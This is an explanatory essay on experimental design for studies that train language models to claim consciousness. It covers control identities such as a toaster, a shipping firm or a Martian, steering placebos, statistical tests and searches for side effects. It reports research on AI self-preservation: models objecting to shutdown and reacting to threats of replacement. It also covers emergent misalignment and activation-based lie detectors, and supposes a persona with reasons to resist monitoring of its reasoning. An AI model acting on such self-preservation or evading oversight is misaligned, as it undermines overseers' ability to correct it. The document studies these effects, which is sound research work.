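Ishikawa and colleagues studied what happens to a model's abilities when it learns to express feelings, fear of death and a will of its own. Further training usually lowers a model's scores somewhat, whatever it teaches, so a comparison with the original models would have mixed that general effect with the effect of learning to express these traits. The researchers therefore trained a second set of copies with the reward reversed.

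In each run, the model answered 90 questions such as "Do you fear death?" several times, and an unmodified copy of the model graded how human-like the answers were. Training then made the higher-graded answers more likely or, for the machine-like identity, the lower-graded ones. The researchers trained five small models in each direction with five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training), for a total of fifty runs. For each model and seed, the two opposite runs started from identical values, so the researchers could subtract one score from the other. The table gives some of the average differences, human-like minus machine-like, in percentage points.

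| Test | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resists common misconceptions | −1.89 | −0.54 | −0.56 | −1.40 | −0.87 |
| Avoids stereotypes when a text leaves the answer open | −1.62 | −0.82 | −0.38 | −3.58 | −0.87 |
| Answers correctly when the text settles the matter | +1.52 | +0.02 | +0.16 | +0.44 | +0.48 |
| Answers correctly, with or without a user's opinion in the question | +0.78 | +0.21 | +0.45 | +0.28 | +1.57 |
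| Changes its answer when a user objects | −0.38 | −0.29 | +0.25 | +1.58 | +2.92 |

The differences are small, but in the first two rows all five models moved in the same direction by more than the spread between seeds. Ishikawa and colleagues suggest that the human-like copies fill gaps with imagination, as people do. Only the Gemma and Llama copies became clearly more willing to change an answer under pressure, so that effect seems to depend on the model family.

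This comparison has an advantage over one with a toaster identity, because both copies practise talking about themselves and their inner lives. One affirms feelings and the other denies them, so subtracting one result from the other removes much of the effect of that practice. But the difference doesn't show which copy changed. Gemma's 3.58 points could mean that the human-like copy got worse at avoiding stereotypes, that the machine-like copy got better, or both. The comparison can also exaggerate the effect of claiming feelings. If claiming feelings raised objections to shutdown by 12 points and denying them lowered objections by 12, the difference would be 24. An arbitrary identity would give researchers a reference point between the two.

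Opposites are also rarely equally far from where the model started. A common measure of that distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities p that a trained copy gives to each possible next word w with the probabilities q that the original gave:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) · ln[p(w)/q(w)]

The divergence is zero when the two models agree. In an invented example, the original model answers "No" to "Are you conscious?" 90% of the time and "Yes" otherwise. A copy trained to say "Yes" 80% of the time has a divergence of about 1.36. A copy trained to say "No" 99% of the time has a divergence of only 0.07, because the original already usually denied being conscious. The copy of GPT-4.1 that learned to deny consciousness was probably a weak comparison for the same reason.

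Ishikawa and colleagues accounted for divergence when choosing which stage of each run to test. They tested the human-like copy at the first stage where its grade passed 7.5, and its opposite at the same stage or an earlier one, so the human-like copy had usually moved further from the original. This was cautious for their purpose, because they wanted to avoid understating the damage to abilities. It would be the wrong choice in a study of values, because the target copy could show a larger shift just from having moved further.

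### A generic version of the target

A generic comparison keeps the aim of the training but drops the particular idea behind it. *When Personas Become Self-Relevant* (2026), a project from a three-day research sprint, studies how Llama 3.1 8B reacts to threats such as shutdown, replacement and attacks on its reputation. The idea was that the model would react less if it didn't identify closely with its persona, an attitude the project calls functional detachment. The project measured this reaction by how far a threat moved the model's activations along a direction between "attached" and "detached" descriptions of the persona. A prompt that described the persona as detached reduced the reaction from 1.533 to 0.790.

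The project then fine-tuned two more copies on pairs of better and worse answers. One learned functional detachment, while the other, generic copy learned not to seek self-preservation, without the idea of detachment. Across 43 threats, both reacted significantly less than the original model, and the generic copy's reaction fell further. Its larger drop is more striking because the direction used to measure the reactions came from the contrast between attachment and detachment, which should have favoured the detached copy.

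Compared with the generic copy, the specific shift has the wrong sign, so there is no reason to think that detachment caused the change. Without that copy, the result would have looked like good evidence for detachment. However, the generic training directly targeted the behaviour under test, and one would expect that to work better than an indirect method. The comparison therefore answers the practical question of whether detachment is worth using, but leaves open whether it has some smaller effect of its own.

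For the model that says it is conscious, a generic version might be an AI that says it is remarkable and irreplaceable but never mentions feelings or experience. If this version objected to shutdown just as much, the first model's objection could also come from a high opinion of itself.

### A placebo for a steering direction

Steering experiments also need comparisons, because pushing a model's activations in any direction can change its answers, and a direction labeled "consciousness" may contain other things. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, built such a direction from 3,096 questions and answers released by Chua and colleagues. They used it to steer Llama 3 8B and two versions of Gemma 2, and asked the models to rate, from 0 to 10, how much various things have minds, intentions or emotions.

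| Thing rated | Models before steering | Models after steering | Average of 500 US residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 7.04 | not asked |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Cars, televisions and other technology | 1.88 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Mountains, the wind and other natural things | 2.26 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.11 | not asked |

Kim and colleagues suggest that a model's view of its own consciousness affects its view of other minds. They also found that steering brought the models' answers closer to Americans' answers on a survey about religion, values and well-being. A simpler explanation is that steering makes the models more likely to say yes. The steering direction is the average activity for answers that affirm consciousness minus the average for answers that deny it, so it may well include a general tendency to affirm.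 After steering, technology got almost the same rating as humans. The ratings for humans barely rose, but they were already at 7, roughly where the other categories ended up.

The answers about the supernatural support the same conclusion. On a scale from 0 (definitely doesn't exist) to 3 (definitely does), the models initially rated vampires 0.84 and hypnotism, which is at least a real practice, 1.82. After steering, they rated vampires 2.12 and hypnotism 2.11, and all 13 items fell between 2.05 and 2.16. A model that saw minds everywhere might believe in ghosts, but it would have no particular reason to find crystal healing as credible as hypnotism. Steering also lowered accuracy by 6.8 points on one of two tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, which suggests some general damage.

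Kim and colleagues did include a placebo, but it tests a different claim. They had found that post-training increased the angle between the direction for attributing minds and the direction for refusing harmful requests from 100 to 110 degrees. To check that this change wasn't merely due to the statements being about robots and animals, they built a placebo direction from statements about the same subjects' physical properties, such as whether a robot is durable. The placebo direction showed no significant turn. This is decent evidence about the geometry, but they did not steer with the placebo, so it can't rule out yes-saying as the cause of the changed answers.

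A placebo for the steering would be a direction of the same strength, derived from answers that affirm or deny something irrelevant, such as running on a toaster. If adding that direction also raised belief in vampires, a general tendency to say yes would be the better explanation. An easier check is to compare responses to opposing statements. The survey includes "I'm always optimistic about my future" and "I hardly ever expect things to go my way", and a model that had become more likely to say yes would agree more with both. Kim and colleagues report these results by group of questions, so readers can't compare responses to the two statements.

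### Arbitrary does not mean inert

The social psychologist Henri Tajfel ran into a similar problem around 1970, in what became known as the minimal-group experiments. He wanted to start with a group membership too empty to have any effect, then add rivalry or a shared history. He and his colleagues told schoolboys in Bristol that they had been grouped by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but had actually assigned them at random. Each boy then divided small sums of money between other boys, never himself, knowing only their code numbers and groups. Even in this baseline condition, the boys favoured their own group, and some accepted less money for it if that widened its lead over the other group.

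Harmless but odd training data can have a similar effect on language models. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer open questions about taste with unpopular preferences in music, architecture and other areas. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the questions from the original work on emergent misalignment.

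Woodruff compared the model trained on unpopular tastes with a copy trained to profess popular tastes in the same contexts and with the same force. The copy gave notably fewer misaligned answers. Unpopular tastes still had their effect when the answers were longer, milder and came with explanations, and the pattern also held in Qwen2.5-32B, so the tastes' unpopularity was probably the cause. A reader of Woodruff's post suggested that the model had inferred an edgy character who enjoys flouting norms, and proposed training another copy to admit the same tastes sheepishly. If the reader is right, the way a model states an arbitrary identity, such as being a toaster, can matter as much as the identity itself, because the model may pick up the values of someone who talks that way.

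Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B in *Position*, a paper that asks for stronger evidence in research on human-like misbehaviour by AI. Of the coherent answers, 5.88% were misaligned. Following an earlier experiment by Bostock, they also trained a copy on 200 ordinary, helpful answers that mentioned manure, stool samples or similar matter, and 4.52% of its coherent answers were misaligned. Other researchers had reported 4.01% after training on deliberately misaligned code. Gupta and colleagues call their figures a benign-shift baseline, meaning the amount of misalignment that an unusual but harmless dataset can produce. They leave open whether it comes from damage, a new persona or weakened safety training.

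Two arbitrary personas can also give very different results. Gupta and colleagues tested two published lie detectors, which read a model's activations, on honest text that looks suspicious. For some of this text, the model completed statements of fact in character, either as an alien from the planet Zorg or as a medieval peasant whose mistakes come from ignorance. One detector wrongly flagged the peasant as deceptive 96% of the time, and the other 4%. Both flagged the alien less than 36% of the time. Researchers who tested only the alien would have missed the worst failure, which is one reason to use several comparison identities.

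A communist identity is risky for the same reasons. Its opinions are unpopular in many settings, and a communist AI might also have views about unpaid labour that apply to its own situation. If the communist copy asked for more autonomy, subtracting its shift from the conscious AI's would remove too much.

### Instructed role-play and Orne's simulators

Chua and colleagues also compared their trained model with GPT-4.1 prompted to act as if it were conscious. The psychiatrist Martin Orne introduced this kind of comparison to hypnosis research in the 1950s. He suspected that hypnotised people were partly doing what they thought hypnotised people do. So he asked people who were hard to hypnotise to fake hypnosis and fool a hypnotist who didn't know which subjects were faking.

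In 1965 Orne and Frederick Evans used these simulators to test the old claim that hypnosis can make people do dangerous things. Five of six hypnotised subjects followed instructions to handle a venomous snake, reach into acid and throw acid at someone, while hidden safeguards kept everyone unharmed. All six simulators did the same. They presumably guessed that no experimenter would let them be harmed.

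This result shows that obedience of this sort is no evidence of hypnosis, because people also obey without it. It doesn't show that the hypnotised subjects were faking. Researchers learn more from differences between the two groups. When Orne suggested to hypnotised subjects that they could see someone who was really elsewhere in the room, some calmly reported seeing the person in both places, which simulators rarely did.

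By the same reasoning, researchers would learn more from the differences between the prompted and trained versions of GPT-4.1, such as which one keeps its claims when challenged, than from the preferences they share. Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which version wrote them, just as Orne's hypnotist didn't know which subjects were pretending to be hypnotized.

Each comparison identity also needs its own simulator, a model prompted to adopt the identity rather than trained to. If a model trained to identify as a conscious AI keeps its claims under attack and a prompted one drops them, the same might be true of any identity learned through training. If a model trained to identify as a toaster also keeps its claims longer than one prompted to, the difference reflects how the identity was assigned and has little to do with consciousness.

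### An identity that nobody meant to assign

An untouched or neutrally trained model can also have an identity that experimenters have overlooked. One researcher created a control for a study of misaligned models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 conversations from a dataset meant to make models helpful and harmless. The control gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time, while the original model gave none.

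The formatting software was part of the cause. When a user supplies no system prompt, Qwen's software silently inserts one: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." That text preceded all 10,000 training conversations and was also present in the test condition that the researcher had treated as clean. When the researcher removed only the sentence naming Qwen, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.99% to 2.08%. Two more training runs with other seeds showed similar drops, from 5.20% to 1.05% and from 5.36% to 1.68%. The original model gave no misaligned answers in 650 attempts with the sentence and none in 650 without it.

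Some of the gap comes from the scoring, which left out incoherent answers. The sentence made the trained copy less coherent, and counting every answer reduces the gap from 2.9 points to 1.7. The researcher also doesn't know why harmless data caused any misalignment, possibly because some of the older replies in the dataset were not harmless. It is also unclear whether the model responded to the name or would have responded to any sentence that had appeared in every example. Testing a prompt of the same length with no identity in it would help distinguish these two explanations.

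A default prompt may therefore supply an identity in a condition labelled "no identity". It could also affect a copy trained to claim that it runs on a toaster. If every training example first tells the model that it is Qwen, the copy learns both self-descriptions, and which one has more influence may depend on the prompt used in testing. Researchers should read the exact text that reaches the model in training and in testing, and test every copy with and without the default prompt.

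### What an arbitrary identity has to match

Ideally, a comparison identity would differ from the target only in the feature the study makes a claim about. Answer length and format are the easiest to match, but the two versions of the conscious-claiming model showed why the amount of training needs to match too. If an identity is harder to train into the model, a copy may need more examples to state it as reliably as the target copy states its own. In that case, a copy trained on an equally large set of neutral examples can show how much the extra training matters.

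Distance from the model's usual output is harder to match. One measure, available before training, is the average of −ln p over all the words in the training answers, where p is the probability the original model gave to each word. A higher average means the answers are less like the model's usual output. The average would be 0.69 if every word had a probability of one half, and 3.0 if every word had a probability of one twentieth. Answers about browning bread may well score higher than answers about being conscious, a subject that is common in a model's training data. Having the model write the answers itself, in role, reduces the gap. After training, the KL divergence between each copy and the original model on ordinary questions measures how far the copy has moved.

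The answers should also discuss the model's own feelings, wishes and opinions to a similar extent. Answers about hardware don't discuss these. Counting first-person sentences doesn't measure this, because "I run on a toaster" and "I feel sad when a conversation ends" both begin with "I".

The last thing to match is whether the identity has interests, because many of the outcomes concern interests. A toaster has no interests, so it has no plans to interrupt and nothing to hide. A Martian in a story has a mission, a home, and a reason to fear capture by humans. A model that presents itself as a Martian therefore has a reason to object to having its reasoning monitored, since monitoring could expose it, and that reason doesn't depend on consciousness. It also has a reason to want lasting memory if it must report home.

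If the comparison identity is a toaster, the conscious AI's shift therefore includes any effect of having interests at all. A Martian comparison removes that effect, but also much of the effect of consciousness, since fictional Martians are usually conscious. To separate the two effects, researchers need an identity with interests but no feelings, such as a company. A small shipping firm has assets, trade secrets and a strong reason to avoid liquidation, and hardly anyone thinks a firm feels anything.

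In the invented example from the previous section, objections to shutdown rose by 30 points for the conscious AI, 24 for the Martian and none for the toaster. If they rose by 20 for the shipping firm, two thirds of the conscious AI's shift could come from having something to lose. If they rose by only 2, having interests without feelings would explain very little of the shift. The questions would need some rewording, because shutdown means something different for a firm.

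| Assigned identity | Describes itself as an AI | Has feelings | Has something to lose | Explanation it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that runs on a toaster | Yes | No | No | Repeating any odd claim about itself |
| An AI that is very fond of lighthouses | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Practice in talking about feelings |
| A shipping firm | No | No | Yes | Having interests to protect |
| A visitor from Mars | No | Yes | Yes | Becoming any character with a life of its own |

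Whether an identity is arbitrary also depends on the outcome being measured. The Martian is a poor arbitrary identity for questions about capture and secrecy, but a reasonable one for a choice between a steady fund and a riskier one, which has no obvious connection with Mars. The shipping firm is reasonable for questions about capture and secrecy but poor for the choice of fund, because a firm probably has an attitude to financial risk.

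### A checklist for choosing the set

Gupta and colleagues include a checklist for research on misalignment. Several of its items also apply to experiments with assigned identities, such as writing down rival explanations in advance and matching contrasting examples on topic, length and tone. A checklist for assigned identities could read as follows.

1. Write down the claim, the outcomes and two to five other explanations for a shift before choosing any identity.
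2. For each explanation, include at least one comparison that shares the suspected cause with the target and lacks the feature under study.
3. Predict what each identity implies for each outcome. If an identity gives the model an obvious reason to shift, don't treat it as arbitrary for that outcome.
4. Include an identity with no interests, one with interests but no feelings, and one with feelings but little to lose.
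5. Match the length, format, tone and confidence of the training answers, as well as the amount of talk about feelings and wishes.
6. Measure how surprising the answers are to the original model, and rewrite the most foreign ones.
7. Train until every copy states its identity equally often in reply to new questions, then report how far each has moved from the original model.
8. Keep the untouched model and a copy trained on neutral data, and don't assume that either the neutral data or the arbitrary identities have no effect.
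9. Add an instructed role-play version of every identity, including the arbitrary ones.
10. Read the full text that reaches the model, including any default system prompt, and test with and without it. Test again with cues from the training data.
11. For steering, add a direction of equal strength built from affirming and denying something irrelevant, and include questions on which a yes-sayer would contradict itself.
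12. Score all copies with the same judge and the same cut-off, without telling the judge which copy is which. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, the share of misaligned answers from a single model ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on these choices.

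## How many comparison identities are needed, and how to test against them

A toaster copy that satisfies every item on that checklist is still only one identity. Researchers want to know whether claiming to be conscious changes a model more than taking on identities in general does. The toaster copy can't answer this alone, because a copy trained as a tax inspector might have shifted much more, or in the other direction.

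### One toaster is a sample of one

Psychologists made the same mistake in studies of whether jurors find children or adults more credible as witnesses. Researchers usually filmed one child and one adult giving the same scripted testimony, and the studies' results contradicted one another. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) describes a later study with 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between the groups. The earlier studies had only tested whether one particular child was more credible than one particular adult, so Wells and Windschitl put the functional sample size of each at one, however many jurors took part.

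Adding jurors doesn't fix the problem of testing only one person from each group. In an example from Wells and Windschitl, adults are more credible than children on average, but the two ranges overlap by about half. A study that randomly picks one adult and one child then has a 10.7% chance of picking a child who is more credible than the adult, and with enough jurors this misleading difference will be statistically significant. Similarly, another thousand answers from a toaster copy would measure the toaster's shift more precisely but provide no information about tax inspectors.

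Statisticians call a factor random when the items in an experiment stand for a larger population, and fixed when researchers care only about those items. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised language researchers for treating words as fixed, and called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) explain in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* that words have quirks just as participants do, so a difference between two word lists may come from the particular words on them. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, describe an analysis that treats participants and stimuli as random, and show that ignoring either one biases the results.

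The problem is easy to miss. Wells and Windschitl sent psychologists a description of an invented study in which strangers gave directions to a man more often than to a woman. Fewer than 15% of the faculty members who replied objected that the study had used only one man and one woman. When the description called them Frank and Judy, 63% did. Writing "the toaster copy" instead of "the arbitrary-identity control" may therefore help readers notice the problem.

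To treat identities as random, researchers need a population to sample from, such as a list of several hundred occupations, objects and fictional characters. They should draw the sample before training anything. Wells and Windschitl concede that truly random sampling is often impossible and that no formula gives the right number of items. Identities chosen to test a particular explanation, such as the shipping firm, are not part of the random sample.

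### Identity, training run and answer

The measured shift Δ differs from one copy to another for three reasons. Identities have different effects, with a standard deviation σ_I. Two training runs on the same data with different seeds produce slightly different models, which adds σ_R. And a model can answer the same question differently each time, which adds σ_A for a single answer. With r training runs per identity and n answers per run, the variance of an identity's measured shift is

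σ_I² + σ_R²/r + σ_A²/(r·n)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that σ_I is 9 percentage points and σ_R is 4, and that researchers train each identity once and collect 800 answers, about 40% of which object to shutdown. Sampling 800 answers adds a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so the total is √(81 + 16 + 3) = 10 points. Ten times as many answers would reduce this to 9.9. Ten training runs, with 800 answers from each, would reduce it to 9.1. Neither change can bring it below 9, because those 9 points come from real differences between identities.

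Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured two of these three kinds of spread for prompted personas. They gave 15 models 100 short persona descriptions, and asked each persona 30 questions from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard survey of moral opinions with answers from 0 to 5. They asked each question ten times. Write μ(p,q) for the average answer of persona p to question q, and σ(p,q) for the standard deviation of its repeated answers. The study defines two measures:

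- Moral susceptibility is the standard deviation of μ(p,q) across personas, averaged over the questions. It is high when a model's stated morals change a lot from one persona to another.
- Moral robustness is 1 divided by the average of σ(p,q). It is high when a model playing the same persona answers consistently.

GPT-4.1 had a susceptibility of 0.82 and a robustness of 14.5. This means its answers varied by about 0.82 points between personas, but by only 1/14.5 ≈ 0.07 points when the same persona answered again. Asking ten more personas would therefore add much more information than asking one persona the same question ten more times, which would add almost none. The spread between repeated answers was about 0.30 points for Grok 4 and less than 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Answers were this consistent partly because the researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word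 choice, to only 0.1. Robustness falls quickly at higher temperatures. These figures describe stated opinions, and decisions could vary more or less.

Fine-tuning can change both measures. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four models on insecure code and then gave them the same persona prompts. Susceptibility rose by 70% on average and robustness fell by 75%. Training on secure code also reduced robustness, by 60%, so most of the instability seems to come from retraining of any kind. The models' answers had also moved to the ends of the scale, so the higher susceptibility doesn't mean that they played the personas with more subtlety. GPT-4o answered 0 or 5 in 19% of cases before training, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. Prompting the original model may therefore produce a different spread than training does, so researchers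 who want to know how much trained identities differ should measure trained copies.

Costa and Vicente also recorded the internal activity of one of the models, Qwen3-235B, under 1,000 persona prompts. Training on insecure code reduced the effective number of directions along which the personas differed, by 10.5% at the last layer, about 7 percentage points more than training on secure code did. But they trained each version only once, and calculated their error bands by repeatedly drawing subsets of the personas. The bands therefore reflect variation between personas but not between training runs, so a second run on the same code could give a result outside them.

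### The rank test

If claiming to be conscious had no special effect, the conscious AI would be just another identity from the list. Its shift would then be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all K + 1 identities, where K is the number of arbitrary ones. If b of the arbitrary identities shift at least as much as the target, the probability that the target would rank so high by luck is

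p = (1 + b)/(K + 1)

If a toaster is the only comparison identity, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5, because the target has a one-in-two chance of producing the larger shift by luck. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes nineteen arbitrary identities, all of which must produce smaller shifts than the target. Wells and Windschitl use similar counting to show that two examples per group are too few. Even if children and adults are equally credible on average, there is a one-in-three chance that two sampled children will both be more credible than two sampled adults, or both less credible. Shuffling the persona labels on a set of answers similarly gives a baseline for the differences expected by chance.

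The test is valid only if the researchers treat the target identity like the comparison identities. They have to choose the identities and the direction of the expected shift in advance, and give every identity the same dose and number of training runs. If they trained six conscious copies and reported only the one that shifted most, the target would have six chances to rank first while each comparison identity had one.

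### The prediction test

A ranking ignores distance. The conscious AI gets the same p whether it beats the runner-up by one point or by forty. The prediction test uses the distances, and so needs fewer identities:

t = (d − m)/(s√(1 + 1/K))

Here d is the target's shift, m is the average shift of the arbitrary identities, and s is the standard deviation of their shifts. The numerator is the specific shift defined earlier. The 1 under the square root accounts for how much single identities vary around their average, and the 1/K accounts for uncertainty about that average. Researchers compare the result with a t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve whose tails are heavier when K is small.

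Suppose, again with invented numbers, that objections to shutdown rise by d = 40 points in the conscious AI and by m = 5 points on average in the arbitrary identities, with s = 10. With eight arbitrary identities, t = 35/(10 × 1.061) = 3.30, which gives a two-sided p of about 0.013. With three, t falls only to 3.03, but p rises to about 0.09 because three identities give a poor estimate of the spread.

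| Arbitrary identities | Smallest possible p in the rank test | p in the prediction test, for d = 40, m = 5, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Cannot be calculated, because one identity has no spread |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.013 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

A common mistake is to leave out the 1 under the square root. The formula then tests whether the average arbitrary identity shifts by a different amount from the target, and such a difference is little evidence that the target is unusual. If the conscious AI had shifted by 20 points, the mistaken formula with eight identities would give p = 0.004. The correct formula would give p = 0.20, which is reasonable because a 20-point shift is only one and a half standard deviations above the average.

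Unlike the rank test, the test that uses the smaller sample assumes that the shifts of arbitrary identities follow a bell curve, and they may well not. Most identities might produce almost no shift while a few, such as characters with reasons to fear capture, produce large ones. A sample of eight could easily miss all of those few, and s would then be much too small. A plot of the shifts will sometimes reveal the problem, but eight points can't show much about the tails of a distribution.

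If the training budget allows, researchers should therefore use nineteen identities and report both tests. They don't need to collect more answers. In the invented case above, eight identities with 800 answers each give a total of 6,400. Dividing these among nineteen identities gives about 337 each and raises the total spread only from 10 points to 10.2.

### Twenty outcomes

If an identity affected none of the 20 preferences Chua and colleagues measured, and the outcomes were independent, testing each one at the 0.05 threshold would produce at least one false positive 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

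The Bonferroni correction solves this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Researchers would need 399 arbitrary identities to get a p-value that small from the rank test, and hardly anyone will train that many copies. The prediction test could meet this threshold with far fewer, but only by relying on the extreme tails of the assumed bell curve, where the assumption is least trustworthy.

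Ranking identities by their largest standardised shift requires only nineteen arbitrary identities. For each outcome, researchers take the shifts of all twenty identities, including the target, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which puts different outcomes on the same scale. They then rank the identities by the largest standardised shift each shows on any outcome. If the target ranks first, p is 0.05 for the whole set of outcomes. No further correction is necessary, because each arbitrary identity is also ranked by its largest shift across the same twenty outcomes. For example, a communist copy might shift most on autonomy and a toaster copy on physical embodiment, and the conscious AI must show a larger shift than both to rank first. The researchers can then attribute an effect to the target on each outcome where its standardised shift is larger than any arbitrary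 identity's on any outcome.

This method works well for one dramatic shift but poorly for many moderate ones, and the consciousness cluster looks more like many moderate shifts. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure suits it better because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, rather than the chance of even one. If the target ranked first on ten of the twenty outcomes, 39 arbitrary identities would be enough to report all ten. Alternatively, researchers can decide beforehand to average the preferences they expect to move together and test only the average.

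### When the toaster shows "no significant difference"

The toaster copy's flat result in *Consciousness Cluster* could mean that the identity had no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one. Suppose that objections to shutdown rose by an average of 6 points across six toaster copies, with a standard error of 5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 19 points. It includes zero, so the result isn't significant, but it also includes 15 points, which would be half of a 30-point shift in the conscious AI.

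An equivalence test can show that an effect is small. Before the experiment, researchers choose a margin, the largest shift they would ignore, such as 5 points in either direction. They need two significant results, one showing that the true shift is above −5 and another showing that it is below 5. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. In the example, the interval runs from about −4 to 16, so the toaster fails the test. If the six copies had shifted by 1 point on average with a standard error of 1.5, the interval would run from −2 to 4 and the toaster would pass.

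Passing would still show only that the toaster identity had little effect, and another arbitrary identity could have a larger one. In the earlier example, the eight arbitrary identities produced an average shift of only 5 points, but with a standard deviation of 10, the 95% prediction interval for a ninth runs from about −20 to 30 points.

Showing that two identities differ also requires testing the difference between their effects, not just whether each effect is significant. If six conscious copies had shifted by 14 points, with the same standard error of 5, their shift would be significant and the toaster's 6-point shift would not. But the difference between them would be 8 points with a standard error of about 7, which is weak evidence that the two differ.

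Costa and colleagues come close to treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. They tested whether models from the same developer had similar moral susceptibility and got p = 0.137. They took the lack of a clear pattern to suggest that susceptibility comes mainly from pretraining. But in their sample of 15 models, the developer accounted for 54% of the variation, compared with about 36% expected by chance with six groups. The sample is too small to tell whether there is a pattern.

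The commenter who disputed the error bars in *Consciousness Cluster* thought the untouched GPT-4.1 should have had them too, because conversations with the automated auditor vary even with the same model. The commenter also didn't see how anyone could construct a 95% confidence interval from six observations, and proposed running the audit 30 times for every model and category, calculating ordinary confidence intervals, and reporting whether copies trained with different seeds differed significantly.

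The commenter is right that the untouched model's score is an estimate like any other, but the complaint about six observations goes too far. Researchers can construct a valid 95% interval from six independent observations by going 2.57 standard errors either side of the average. The more familiar 1.96 would give an interval that contains the true value only about 89% of the time. Both figures assume the observations come from a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which six observations are too few to check. Thirty audits per model would measure each trained copy much better, but would not reduce the spread between training runs or between identities.

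### Searching for differences nobody predicted

Every test so far needs a list of outcomes, and an assigned identity may change something that isn't on it. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a pipeline that searches for differences between an original model and a modified one.

1. Sort a large set of prompts into groups by topic, and have both models answer them.
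2. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from one group, and have it describe how the two models differ, for example "the second model turns entertainers into politicians".
3. Give this description to another language model, together with new answers from the same group, and have it score how well each answer fits one model or the other, without knowing which model wrote it.
4. Keep the description if the scores separate the two models significantly, after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all the descriptions.

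Pope and colleagues first tested the pipeline on known differences. They prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to adopt each of 36 personas and ran the search four times per persona, using prompts on other subjects. In every run, at least one description identified the persona. On average, 65% of the prompt groups produced such a description.

They then searched for unplanned effects of three real modifications. In one, they had changed ten facts in a Llama 3 model by directly editing its parameters. Yes-or-no tests showed almost no change in the model's expressed traits, but in longer answers it drifted towards politics in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and was more willing to justify harm. One of the edited facts involved the capital of Albania, which probably explains some of the drift. The pipeline also seems able to return a negative result. When Pope and colleagues compared Llama 2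 with a version trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 descriptions based on prompts about personality and values passed the test.

A description that passes helps tell two models apart, but it may not be accurate in every detail. For a copy trained to claim that it is conscious, many descriptions would presumably concern style or repeat that claim. The pipeline also compares only two models at a time, so it can't show whether a difference is specific to the target identity.

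The rank test would be circular if researchers took the most striking difference that the pipeline finds in the conscious AI and measured it in nineteen arbitrary identities, because they would have picked the outcome on which the target moved most. A pirate copy would likewise rank first if the outcome were nautical vocabulary. A fair comparison would run the same search on every identity and rank them by how well each one's best description separates it from the untouched model on new prompts. Pope and colleagues put the cost at about nine cents per description, so searching 135 prompt groups for each of twenty identities would cost around $240.

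## Identities given in a prompt: changes in style and changes in decisions

Assigning twenty identities through prompts takes far less compute than training twenty copies of a model. Prompted identities usually change how a model describes itself much more than what it does. But some change its decisions a great deal. One proposed explanation is that their wording names something the model can do.

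### The agreeable persona

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared what 12 chat models reported about themselves with how they behaved. The models ranged from the small Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They filled in standard personality questionnaires and then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

- For risk-taking, the model decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, and a bad card loses points and ends the game.
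- For social bias, it assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups.
- For honesty, it answers a factual question and rates its confidence, then sees its own answer and rates its confidence again. This gives one score for overconfidence and another for inconsistency.
- For sycophancy, it answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user who favours the opposite answer. The score is how often it switches.

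The questionnaires predicted little about behavior on the tasks. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction found in research on people, which is about what chance would give.

Han and colleagues then prompted the models to be agreeable, using lists of words for that trait. They measured how well each score predicted whether the model had been given the persona. The coefficient β is the change in the log-odds that the model had the persona for each standard deviation increase in the score. For self-reported agreeableness, β was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds by e^3.95, or about 52. For sycophancy, β was 0.03 (p = 0.67), which multiplies the odds by 1.03. A persona with strong self-control likewise changed the questionnaire answers but had no significant effect on the card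 game.

The contrast rests on only two tasks. The sycophancy result also depended somewhat on wording, since one of the three versions of the agreeable persona gave a significant β of 0.32. An agreeable person may still have firm moral opinions, so a model that keeps its answer to a dilemma isn't necessarily out of character.

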